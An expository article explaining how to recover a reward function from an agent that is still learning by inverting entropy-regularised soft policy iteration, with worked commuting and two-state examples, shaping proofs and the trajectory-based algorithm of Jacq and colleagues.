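# Recovering a reward function by inverting entropy-regularised policy iteration

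## Rewards, policies and soft policy iteration

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses a numerical reward to improve its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from observations of that behaviour. Most IRL methods assume that the agent has finished learning and acts optimally, or close to it. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that the agent is still improving, using a rule called soft policy iteration. Under that rule, the reward determines how the agent's behaviour changes from one round to the next, so an observer who sees the change can infer the reward.

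The *learner* is the observed agent while it is still improving. An *expert* is an observed agent whose behaviour has stopped changing and is optimal or nearly so. The *observer* is whoever sees the behaviour and wants the reward. (Readers who go to the wider literature should watch the first of these words. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow an older convention in which the "learner" is the party that does the watching.)

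### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and when γ is near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent aims for a policy with a high expected discounted sum of rewards.

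A driver who is new to a town drives to work every morning. Home is the first state, where the driver can take the ring road, which reaches work in 20 minutes, or the back streets, which reach a junction in 15. The junction is the second state, where turning left takes 10 more minutes to reach work and turning right takes 4. The reward for each leg is minus the number of minutes it takes. The dynamics are deterministic, and γ can be 1 because every trip ends after at most two choices. The best route is the back streets and then right, which takes 19 minutes. The driver doesn't know this yet, and starts by choosing each action with probability 1/2 in both states.

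The Q-function measures how good an action is under a given policy:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ], starting with action a in state s and following π from then on.

For the driver who chooses at random, the ring road has a Q-value of −20 and the back streets have −15 − 7 = −22, because the two turns at the junction average 7 minutes. The back streets have the lower value only because this driver sometimes takes the slower turn at the junction.

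The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q^π(s',a') ],

where the dynamics supply the next state s' and the policy supplies the next action a'. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, show how to turn such equations into an algorithm. Start from any guess at the values, apply the right-hand side over and over, and the guess converges on the true values of the policy. Then improve the policy greedily: in every state, switch to the action with the highest Q-value. The new policy is never worse than the old one, and alternating the two steps, which is policy iteration, leads to an optimal policy. The driver would first switch to the ring road, and would also resolve to turn right if ever at the junction again. At the next evaluation the back streets score −15 − 4 = −19, and the driver moves to them for good.

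### The inverse problem

In IRL, the observer knows every part of the Markov decision process except the reward, and also has either the agent's policy or a record of its states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains that policy or record.

Many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. If r is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The zero reward therefore explains a driver who takes the 19-minute route every day as well as it explains one who takes the 25-minute route. For this reason, Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The reward stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch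 trace to Russell in 1998 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Many rewards besides the zero reward are consistent with the expert's behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and so does shaping, a state-dependent adjustment whose effects cancel along any path. This makes the error in an inferred reward hard to measure, because rewards that look far apart can lead to the same behaviour, and a difference at a few states can change behaviour greatly. Arora and Doshi recommend finding the best policy for the inferred reward and measuring how much worse it performs than the expert's policy under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so the test is suitable for experiments but not for use in the field.

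### Adding entropy

Policy iteration as described above is a poor model of an observed learner. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action unless two actions tie exactly, so it rules out a driver trying both routes in the same week. Agents that are still learning do try different actions, and Jacq and colleagues give this as their reason for moving to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for randomness.

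The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair choice between two. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

α is the temperature. Higher values give more random policies, and as α goes to zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) omits α from most of its formulas because dividing the reward by α has the same effect. This is harmless when training an agent, but it matters to an observer trying to recover the reward. Behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so doubling both leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged. The observer therefore can't determine the size of the reward without knowing α from another source.

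The soft Q-function counts the entropy bonus along with the reward, and its Bellman equation is

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q^π(s',a') − α ln π(a'|s') ].

The new term, averaged over a', is the entropy bonus at the next state. Q^π(s,a) excludes the bonus at the current state because the action a has already been chosen. As in the ordinary case, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to Q^π. Haarnoja and colleagues prove this for a finite set of actions, which keeps the entropy bounded.

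Improvement needs one more tool. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions,

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) ),

is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. Now fix a state s and ask which distribution π' over actions gives the best mix of soft Q-value and entropy. Write B for the distribution that gives each action the probability exp(Q^π(s,a)/α)/Z(s), where Z(s) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra shows that for any π',

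E[ Q^π(s,a) ] + α H(π') = α ln Z(s) − α KL(π'‖B),

with the expectation over actions drawn from π'. The first term on the right doesn't depend on π', and the second is at its best, zero, only when π' = B. So the improved policy is

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp( Q₁(s,a)/α ),

where Q₁ is the soft Q-function of the old policy π₁. This is soft policy improvement, and alternating it with soft evaluation is soft policy iteration. It gives every action some probability, and it is the greedy choice once the entropy bonus is part of the score.

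Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the step never lowers the soft Q-value of any action in any state. The identity above shows that the new policy does at least as well as the old one for a single choice. Substituting this into the Bellman equation for each successive state extends the result to all later choices. Repeating the two steps therefore converges on the best policy for reward plus entropy. This can be done exactly only when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, so their algorithm, soft actor-critic, approximates it with neural networks.

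The guarantee covers reward and entropy together, so the reward alone can fall. A driver who began by taking the 19-minute route every day would take the ring road about one morning in four after one soft improvement at α = 1.

For the driver who starts at random, the same temperature gives this sequence:

| Policy | Takes the back streets | Turns right at the junction | Average trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
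| π₁ (random) | 50% | 50% | 21.0 min |
| π₂ | 21% | 99.8% | 19.8 min |
| π₃ | 73% | 99.8% | 19.3 min |
| π₄ | 73% | 99.8% | 19.3 min |

The second column falls before it rises. At the first evaluation the back streets score −15 − 7 + 0.69 = −21.31 against −20 for the ring road, so the driver shifts towards the ring road, away from the better route. The back streets come out ahead only after the turn at the junction has improved. An observer who read each shift as a sign of what the driver likes would wrongly conclude from the first round that the driver prefers the ring road. Any correct inversion therefore has to account for what the old policy would do next.

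The policy does not change after π₃. In any entropy-regularised problem, the optimal policy is the only one that soft improvement leaves unchanged, and Jacq and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. The final policy is more random at higher temperatures. At α = 0.2 the driver ends up on the back streets 99% of the time, and at α = 5 only 61%.

Adding entropy also mostly solves the problem of the zero reward. With no reward, the driver's objective is entropy alone, and the only optimal policy is to take each of the three routes on a third of mornings. Any other behaviour is evidence against a zero reward. The problems of shaping and scale remain.

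### Watching an expert and watching a learner

The simplest way to use observed behaviour is to copy it. Behavioural cloning does this without a reward, by fitting action probabilities to observed pairs of states and actions, typically by choosing the policy that makes the observed actions most likely. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy can reproduce a right turn at a particular intersection, but it has little information about what to do at intersections the expert never visited, and its small errors tend to take it to such places. A method that recovers the reward might learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful anywhere in the city.

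Maximum-entropy IRL is the standard way to recover a reward from an expert. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert has one fixed reward, a weighted sum of features such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They ask for a distribution over whole paths whose average features match those of the expert's paths. Many distributions pass that test, so they take the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. When the dynamics are certain, the result is

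P(path) ∝ exp( total reward of the path ).

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely than worse ones. The expert can therefore take a bad route occasionally, as long as worse routes are correspondingly rarer. The driver's final policy π₃ has this form, since with γ = 1 and α = 1 the probabilities of the three routes are proportional to exp(−minutes).

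Random dynamics complicate this, because a path depends on chance as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Later work changed the entropy instead. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends causal entropy when the dynamics are random. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the agent's choices, given only what the agent knows at each step, and leaves out the randomness of the world.

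The method predicted real drivers' routes well. Ziebart and colleagues collected twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitted the reward weights on a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted routes for the rest. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the taxi drove, compared with 72.4% for a prediction of the fastest route. A fixed reward with some noise reasonably describes these drivers, who drove the city for a living.

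It is a much worse description of someone who is still finding out what works. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers, so the early choices are not noise around a settled taste. They also point out that softmax choice, the kind of randomness that maximum-entropy methods allow for, is not in itself a model of learning. It describes an agent that optimises imperfectly, and nothing in it makes the agent improve.

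The commute shows how much this can distort the fitted reward. Suppose an observer logs equally many mornings under π₁, π₂ and π₃, pools them, and fits a maximum-entropy expert with a separate reward for each route. The ring road accounts for 52% of the pooled trips, the back streets with a right turn for 40%, and the back streets with a left turn for 8%. The fitted reward makes the ring road about a quarter of a minute better than the right-turn route, when it is actually a minute worse. Logging more mornings in the same proportions would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

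The same mornings become informative if the three policies are kept separate. Early on, the driver turns left at the junction on a quarter of all trips, but later almost never does. An expert with policy π₃ takes that route about twice in a thousand trips, so an observer with a few weeks of data would probably never see it and would have to guess how bad it is. Jacq and colleagues point out that learners in general reveal what to avoid as well as what to do, because they make mistakes and, ideally, correct them.

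The observer's aim also changes, from matching an expert to outperforming a learner. Jacq and colleagues imagine Alice learning a board game by playing against her grandfather, who is not a great player, while her friend Bob watches without understanding their language. They ask whether Bob could learn to beat them both. In the driver's case, suppose the observer stops watching after the first improvement. The driver then takes the ring road four mornings out of five and averages 19.8 minutes, and a clone would do the same. An observer who has recovered the reward from the change between π₁ and π₂ can take the back streets, turn right, and be at work in 19 minutes. But unlike the clone, this observer has to assume that the driver improves by the soft rule and at a known temperature.

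## Recovering a reward from one exact policy improvement

Suppose the observer knows two successive policies of the learner, π₁ and π₂, and knows that a single soft policy improvement turned π₁ into π₂. The observer also knows the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the temperature α. Jacq and colleagues prove that the observer can then write down a reward that equals the learner's true reward up to shaping. This case is idealised, since a real observer has to estimate the policies from behaviour, but it shows the most that one round of learning can reveal.

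### A world with two states

The following example is small enough to check by hand. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.5, the temperature is 1, and the learner starts with the uniform policy π₁, which takes each action half the time.

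To evaluate π₁, write V(s) for the soft value of a state: the average soft Q-value of the next action plus the entropy bonus for choosing it. Under π₁ that bonus is ln 2, or 0.693, so

V(A) = 0.693 + ½ [ 0.5 V(A) + 0.5 V(B) ]

V(B) = 0.693 + ½ [ 1 + 0.5 V(B) + 0.5 V(A) ].

The solution is V(A) = 1.636 and V(B) = 2.136. The soft Q-value of an action is its reward plus half the value of the state it leads to, and π₂ picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value.

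| State and action | True reward | Soft Q under π₁ | π₁ | π₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | 0 | 0.818 | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| A, move | 0 | 1.068 | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| B, stay | 1 | 2.068 | 0.5 | 0.777 |
| B, move | 0 | 0.818 | 0.5 | 0.223 |

The observer has the last two columns and wants the first column of numbers.

### Shaping

Take any function g that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward from r to

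r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s) − γ E[ g(s') ],

where the dynamics supply s'. This is shaping. The agent receives g(s) for acting in s, and pays γ g(s') for the state it arrives in. One step later it receives g(s') for acting there, which the discount shrinks to exactly the amount it has just paid. Along a whole path everything cancels except the g of the starting state, and the agent has no control over where it starts.

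Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a way to speed up learning. A designer can reward an agent for getting closer to a goal, and as long as the extra rewards have this form, they don't change which policy is best. If the agent got a bonus for approaching the goal but no matching penalty for retreating, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by walking back and forth. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make the best policy under the new reward suboptimal under the original one. Their formula has the opposite sign, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so g here is −Φ.

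That result concerns ordinary optimal policies. For an observer of a learner, the relevant fact is that shaping also leaves every single soft improvement unchanged, whatever policy the learner starts from. The proof begins with the soft Bellman equation for a policy π and reward r:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q(s',a') − α ln π(a'|s') ].

Add g(s) to both sides. Then, on the right, subtract γ E[g(s')] from the reward and add it back inside the expectation:

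Q(s,a) + g(s) = { r(s,a) + g(s) − γ E[g(s')] } + γ E[ Q(s',a') + g(s') − α ln π(a'|s') ].

The expression in braces is r̃(s,a), so Q + g satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r̃. Since that equation has only one solution, Q + g is the soft Q-function of π under r̃. Shaping the reward by g therefore adds g(s) to every soft Q-value in state s.

The improved policy under r̃ is therefore proportional to

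exp( (Q(s,a) + g(s))/α ) = exp( Q(s,a)/α ) · exp( g(s)/α ).

The last factor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Soft improvement therefore turns π into the same new policy under both rewards. The two rewards also share an optimal policy, since that is the only policy soft improvement leaves unchanged.

The converse also holds. Suppose two rewards r and r̃ turn π into the same new policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two lists of numbers give the same softmax probabilities only if they differ by a constant. So in each state, the soft Q-values under the two rewards differ by an amount g(s) that doesn't depend on the action. Substituting Q + g into the Bellman equation for r̃ gives r̃ = r + g(s) − γ E[g(s')]. One exact improvement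 therefore determines the reward up to shaping, and no method can narrow it further from the same data.

The two-state world has four unknown rewards. The policy π₂ gives two independent numbers, the chance of moving in A and the chance of staying in B, which leaves g(A) and g(B) free.

If a reward consists entirely of shaping, then without entropy every action in state s has the Q-value g(s), so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) characterises the shaping terms as exactly the rewards under which, for every policy, no action is better or worse than the policy's average. If the reward may also depend on the next state, there is another ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate track separately: shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action doesn't change the policy, provided the average reward for that action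 stays the same. This ambiguity doesn't arise here because the rewards have the form r(s,a).

Unlike shaping, rescaling the reward at a fixed temperature α changes the soft improvement, so an observer who knows α can also determine the reward's scale.

### The inversion

Let Q₁ be the soft Q-function of π₁ under the true, unknown reward r. Soft improvement gives

π₂(a|s) = exp( Q₁(s,a)/α ) / Z(s),

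where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q₁(s,a)/α) over the actions. Take logarithms and multiply by α:

α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) − α ln Z(s).

The observer knows the left side. On the right is the function the observer wants, shifted by a number that depends only on the state. Call that number f(s) = −α ln Z(s). By the result on shaping, Q₁ + f is the soft Q-function of π₁ for the shaped reward

r₁₂(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s') ].

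So α ln π₂ is a soft Q-function of π₁, for a reward in the right family. It must satisfy the soft Bellman equation for that reward:

α ln π₂(a|s) = r₁₂(s,a) + γ E[ α ln π₂(a'|s') − α ln π₁(a'|s') ].

The next action a' comes from π₁, because π₁ is the policy that the learner evaluated. The average of ln π₂ − ln π₁ over actions drawn from π₁ is minus the KL divergence from π₁ to π₂. Write KL(s) for KL(π₁(·|s)‖π₂(·|s)). Moving the expectation to the other side gives

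**r₁₂(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ KL(s') ].**

This is Theorem 2 of Jacq and colleagues. Everything on the right is known to the observer, and r₁₂ has the same optimal policy as r. (Readers who check the published appendix should know that its proofs contain a few slips. The temperature is missing from the softmax and from f, a γ is missing from one line about shaping, and one g has the wrong sign. The theorem itself is correct.)

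The first term gives high reward to the actions that the learner now favours. If γ were 0 it would be the whole answer, because an agent that cares only about the next reward reveals its preferences directly. With a positive γ the learner's new preferences also reflect what π₁ would have done afterwards, and the KL term corrects for this. The identity in the derivation of soft improvement shows what the term measures. Apply it to π₁ itself and it becomes

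α KL(s) = α ln Z(s) − V(s).

The right side is the gain, in reward plus entropy, from using π₂ instead of π₁ to choose one action in s and then returning to π₁. So the formula adds credit to actions that lead to states where the learner has just improved a lot.

The new driver's commute needs this correction because the first improvement shifts the driver towards the ring road, the slower route. The log-probabilities alone put the ring road ahead by 1.31. But the back streets lead to the junction, where the driver has just learned to turn right and the KL divergence is 2.31, while the ring road leads straight to work, where there is nothing left to choose. The right turn also has a log-probability, but it is only −0.002. Adding the 2.31 puts the back streets ahead by 1.00, the true difference in minutes, so the observer recovers the driver's ranking of the routes even though the driver shifted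 towards the slower one.

The derivation does not require π₂ to be better than π₁. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the theorem to several agents learning at once, and likewise notes that its version depends on how agents update their policies, not on whether the updates help them.

The temperature α multiplies the whole formula, so an observer who has only α wrong still recovers the correct reward up to shaping and a positive scale factor. An agent that maximises this reward without an entropy bonus still finds an optimal policy, but an agent that keeps the bonus will be too random or not random enough.

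### Inverting the example

In the two-state world, the KL divergence between the uniform policy and π₂ is 0.008 in A, where the learner's behaviour has barely changed, and 0.184 in B. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the theorem gives these rewards:

| State and action | ln π₂ | + 0.5 × KL at the next state | = Recovered reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | −0.826 | 0.004 | −0.822 | 0 |
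| A, move | −0.576 | 0.092 | −0.484 | 0 |
| B, stay | −0.252 | 0.092 | −0.160 | 1 |
| B, move | −1.502 | 0.004 | −1.498 | 0 |

The recovered rewards differ greatly from the true ones. All four are negative, and those for the two actions in A differ by about a third of a point, even though the true rewards are equal. An observer who took the recovered rewards as the learner's preferences would conclude that the learner enjoys moving out of A for its own sake.

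Shaping accounts for every difference. The derivation gives f(s) = −ln Z(s), which is −1.644 in A and −2.320 in B. Adding f(s) − 0.5 f(s') to the true reward gives:

- A, stay: 0 − 1.644 + 0.822 = −0.822
- A, move: 0 − 1.644 + 1.160 = −0.484
- B, stay: 1 − 2.320 + 1.160 = −0.160
- B, move: 0 − 2.320 + 0.822 = −1.498

The observer can't carry out this check, because computing Z requires the true Q-values, but doesn't need to, because only the discounted totals along paths matter to an agent. Starting in A, an agent that moves to B and stays there earns a total of 1 under the true reward and −0.644 under the recovered one. An agent that stays in A forever earns 0 and −1.644. The recovered reward lowers the total by 1.644 in both cases, as it does for every other infinite path from A. It lowers the total for every path from B by 2.320. Both rewards therefore rank the paths from a given state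 in the same order, with the same differences between their totals.

### The soft-advantage form

Since every shaped version of the reward is equally good under the same dynamics, the observer can pick a convenient one. The expected KL divergence at the next state is the only part of r₁₂ that involves the dynamics, and it already looks like half of a shaping term. Shaping r₁₂ by g(s) = α KL(s) supplies the other half:

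r₁₂(s,a) + α KL(s) − αγ E[ KL(s') ] = α [ ln π₂(a|s) + KL(s) ].

The expectations cancel, leaving an expression that depends only on the two policies and the temperature. The observer can compute it one state at a time, without knowing the transition dynamics or γ.

This reward is the soft advantage of π₁, meaning the soft Q-value of an action minus the soft value of its state. Substituting the two expressions found above, α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) − α ln Z(s) and α KL(s) = α ln Z(s) − V(s), cancels the terms in Z and leaves Q₁(s,a) − V(s). In the example, the four values are −0.818 for staying and −0.568 for moving in A, and −0.068 for staying and −1.318 for moving in B. They equal the soft Q-values in the first table minus the soft state values, which are 1.636 in A and 2.136 in B.

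In each state, the soft advantages average −0.693 under π₁, whereas ordinary advantages average to zero under their own policy. The entropy bonus of 0.693 exactly offsets this average, so π₁ would have a soft value of zero everywhere if the learner received the soft advantage as its reward. No other reward consistent with the observed improvement has this property, so choosing the soft advantage amounts to setting the old policy's value to zero in every state. In the counterpart without entropy, Skalse and Abate prove that the ordinary advantage function of any fixed policy determines the reward up to shaping and shifts between next states.

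If the learner has finished learning, π₁ and π₂ are the same policy, the KL divergence is zero, and the formula reduces to α ln π(a|s). An expert's log-probabilities are therefore a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. While a learner is still improving, leaving out the KL term introduces an error. In the two-state world, the logarithm of π₂ is the true reward plus shaping plus an error of −0.5 KL(s'), which penalises arriving in B by 0.092 and arriving in A by only 0.004. The error is small here, but in the commute it was large enough to make the slower route look better.

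Two recent papers on training language models rely on a closely related result. In their setting, the objective penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy, so the log-probability is replaced by the log-ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proves that for the optimal policy this log-ratio recovers the optimal advantage exactly. The paper uses it as a substitute reward for language-model agents, which avoids modelling the randomness of the environment. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out a limit that also applies to the learner's case: the log-ratio gives only differences between action values, and absolute values also require a value for each state that satisfies the Bellman equation.

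### What the dynamics are still needed for

A reward can be computed without any knowledge of the dynamics because the learner has already used them. Its soft Q-values take into account where each action leads, and so does the soft advantage, which is derived from them.

The observer still needs the dynamics to do better than the learner. If an agent receives the soft advantage as its reward but considers only the next step, its soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q₁(s,a)/α). This is π₂, so the agent only copies the learner. To improve on π₂, it must look further ahead, which requires either a model of the dynamics or interaction with the environment. In the two-state world, an agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.5 and α = 1 moves out of A 59% of the time and stays in B 79% of the time, compared with 56% and 78% for the learner. Without an entropy bonus, it would always move out of A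 and always stay in B.

The dynamics and discount factor must also be the ones the learner faced. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the advantage of an optimal policy a "heavily *entangled*" reward, because its value for each action depends on what is best in the original environment. They found several cases in which an agent trained on such a reward mimicked the expert and behaved badly once the environment changed. Their explanation is that a shaping term cancels along a path only if it refers to the state the agent reaches. If an action leads to a different state after the change, the recovered reward still contains the shaping term for the old state.

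The same thing happens to a learner's soft advantage. Suppose someone swaps the two actions in A, so that "stay" now leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. Both actions earn nothing under the true reward, so an agent that knows the true reward swaps them too and still goes from A to B 59% of the time. An agent rewarded with the recovered soft advantage still gets 0.25 more for "move" than for "stay", a difference that reflected the value of reaching B before the swap, and it now goes to B only 46% of the time. If its reward is r₁₂, it goes to B 42% of the time, so r₁₂ is no safer even though it uses the dynamics explicitly.

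Knowing the dynamics isn't enough to undo the shaping and recover r. The observer would also have to know f, and the two policies contain no information about it. Knowing the dynamics does let the observer test further assumptions about the reward, for example that it depends only on the state.

### The exact test in a grid world

Jacq and colleagues checked the theorem on a small grid with deterministic moves. The goal is in the bottom-right corner, and a small reward in the bottom-left corner makes the best path go past that corner. The agent should avoid the middle square because of the dynamics there, not its reward, so an observer could wrongly infer that the square has a low reward. The discount factor was 0.96 and the temperature 0.3. The learner's first policy was uniform, and its second was the exact soft improvement of the first. The observer received both policies, computed r₁₂,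 and found the soft-optimal policy for it. The scores below are totals of true reward plus entropy bonus.

| Agent | Reward it used | Score | Shortfall from the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner, π₁ | true reward | −19.7 | 25.4 |
| Learner, π₂ | true reward | 0.72 | 4.95 |
| Observer | r₁₂ | 5.68 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Observer | state-only reward | 5.68 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

The observer's score equals the best possible one to within rounding error. This result was guaranteed if the proof and code were correct, because the researchers produced π₂ with the rule that the inversion assumes and gave the observer the exact policies. The experiment therefore checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about real learners. It does show that one improvement can contain enough information for the observer to act optimally, even though the uniform policy reveals nothing about the reward and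 π₂ falls well short of the optimum.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to remove the shaping. The true reward in this grid depends only on the state, and the observer may know that much. Jacq and colleagues therefore looked for a state-only reward r̄(s) and a shaping function f(s) that together reproduce r₁₂, by minimising

Σ ( r₁₂(s,a) − r̄(s) − f(s) + γ E[ f(s') ] )²

over all states and actions. With one free number per state for each function, this is a convex problem, so the minimisation can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The result matched the true reward in every square up to a small constant. The constant is unavoidable, since shaping by the same number c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward and the result is still state-only. In deterministic worlds, whether everything else is settled depends on how the actions connect the states.

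The recovery relies on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, and the observer can sometimes detect that this assumption is false. It is false in the two-state world, where staying in B earns 1 and moving out of B earns 0. If a state-only reward had produced the recovered numbers, the gap between the two actions in each state would have to come entirely from the shaping. The gap in A would then require f(A) − f(B) to be 0.676, while the gap in B would require it to be 2.676. No f satisfies both, so the regression would leave an error that more data could not remove, and the observer would know that the reward depends on the action as well as the state.

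## Recovering a reward from a learner's trajectories alone

An observer of a real learner sees its states and actions but not its policies. The data are K batches D₁, …, D_K, where Dₖ holds the state-action pairs that the learner produced while following its k-th policy, πₖ. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm for this case estimates a policy from each batch, inverts each policy change using the formula for an exact improvement, and fits one reward to all the results.

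### Batches from a fixed policy

The inversion formula relates one policy to the next, so each batch has to come from a single policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes this easy because it keeps its policy fixed for thousands of steps between updates. This is one reason Jacq and colleagues chose PPO for the learners in their larger experiments. Soft actor-critic can update after every action, in which case each policy produces only one state-action pair, far too little data to estimate the policy.

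The observer can then pool data from neighbouring policies, at a price. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, clone one policy from a bundle of B consecutive trajectories, each with T state-action pairs. Suppose that consecutive policies never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of actions in any state. The expected squared error of the clone, measured in the same way, is then at most

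4γ(B−1)ε/(1−γ) + 4L/(BT) + 2ε²(B−1)²

with high probability, where L grows with the number of candidate policies and with the confidence required. The middle term falls as the bundle grows, and the other two rise because the policies in the bundle drift apart. A single trajectory has the bound 2L/T.

With L = 10, T = 100 and γ = 0.9, the single-trajectory bound is 0.20. A bundle of ten lowers it to 0.07 if ε is 0.0001, but no bundle size improves on the single trajectory if ε is 0.001. So pooling helps only when the learner changes very slowly, which leaves the observer little change to invert.

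### Cloning the policies

The algorithm starts by fitting a policy π̂ₖ to each batch. It maximises

Σₖ Σ_{(s,a)∈Dₖ} [ ln π̂ₖ(a|s) + λ H(π̂ₖ(·|s)) ].

The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning. The second is an entropy term that keeps the cloned policy from becoming too deterministic. The observer chooses its weight λ, which is unrelated to the learner's temperature α.

The entropy term matters because the next step uses the log-probabilities as rewards. After one soft improvement, the driver in the commuting example turns left at the junction about once in 400 visits. An observer with a few weeks of data will probably see no left turns, so plain cloning would give the left turn a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity instead of −6.0. The KL divergence at the junction would also be infinite, since the driver turned left half the time under the first policy.

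With the entropy term, the log-odds against an action that never appears in the data level off at about 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, the left turn would look 10 minutes worse than the right turn, when it is actually 6 minutes worse. More data without a left turn would not change this. The observer's choice of λ therefore largely determines the recovered penalty for actions that the learner has almost stopped taking.

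The log-probabilities of rare actions that do appear are also hard to estimate. In 500 visits to a state, an action with probability 1% appears about five times, and the standard error of its estimated log-probability is about 0.45. Inverting the first improvement also requires knowing π₂ in the states that π₁ visited, but the observer sees π₂ only in the states that π₂ visits, and it may rarely visit some of the states needed. The driver's second policy reaches the junction on only about one morning in five, although what the driver has learned there determines which route is better.

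### Estimating the KL terms

The inversion formula also needs the KL divergence from each policy to the next. The algorithm fits a function ρₖ(s) to it by minimising

Σₖ Σ_{(s,a)∈Dₖ} ( ρₖ(s) − ln[ π̂ₖ(a|s) / π̂ₖ₊₁(a|s) ] )².

A least-squares fit to a noisy target converges to the target's average. The actions in Dₖ come from πₖ, so in each state the average log-ratio is the KL divergence from πₖ to πₖ₊₁, apart from errors in the clones.

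The observer could instead put the log-ratios directly into the reward targets. Jacq and colleagues found that using separate networks for the policies and the divergences reduced noise in the targets and improved the learned rewards. They didn't need the extra networks in their grid world, because they could compute the divergences from the cloned policies and the known dynamics.

### One reward, a separate shaping for each improvement

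Each observed transition from s to s' under action a now supplies a target:

yₖ(s,a,s') = α ln π̂ₖ₊₁(a|s) + αγ ρₖ(s').

This is the exact formula with the policies and the KL term replaced by estimates, and the average over next states replaced by the observed next state. If the estimates were perfect, the targets from improvement k would average to the true reward plus a shaping term. The shaping term depends on k because it comes from the normalising constant of soft improvement k.

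Averaging the targets would mix these shapings. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of mornings from the driver's first two policies. At home, the shaping functions for the two improvements differ by 1.08. This difference does not cancel, because the first batch supplies 70% of the trips by the back streets but only 39% of those by the ring road. Averaging therefore puts the back streets (with a right turn) ahead by 1.34 minutes instead of 1.

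The algorithm therefore fits a common reward r̂ and a separate function fₖ for each improvement, minimising

Σₖ Σ_{(s,a,s')∈Dₖ} ( yₖ(s,a,s') − r̂(s,a) − fₖ(s) + γ fₖ(s') )².

The fit puts what the improvements share into r̂ and what is specific to each one into its fₖ. It still can't remove shaping entirely, because adding a shaping term to r̂ and subtracting the same term from every fₖ leaves the loss unchanged. Many rewards therefore fit equally well.

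(The published losses contain three slips. The entropy term has a minus sign although the algorithm maximises the expression, the target lacks the logarithm, and the sum for cloning stops one batch short of the last policy that the other losses use. The shaping term also has the opposite sign from the one here, but that is harmless because fₖ is free.)

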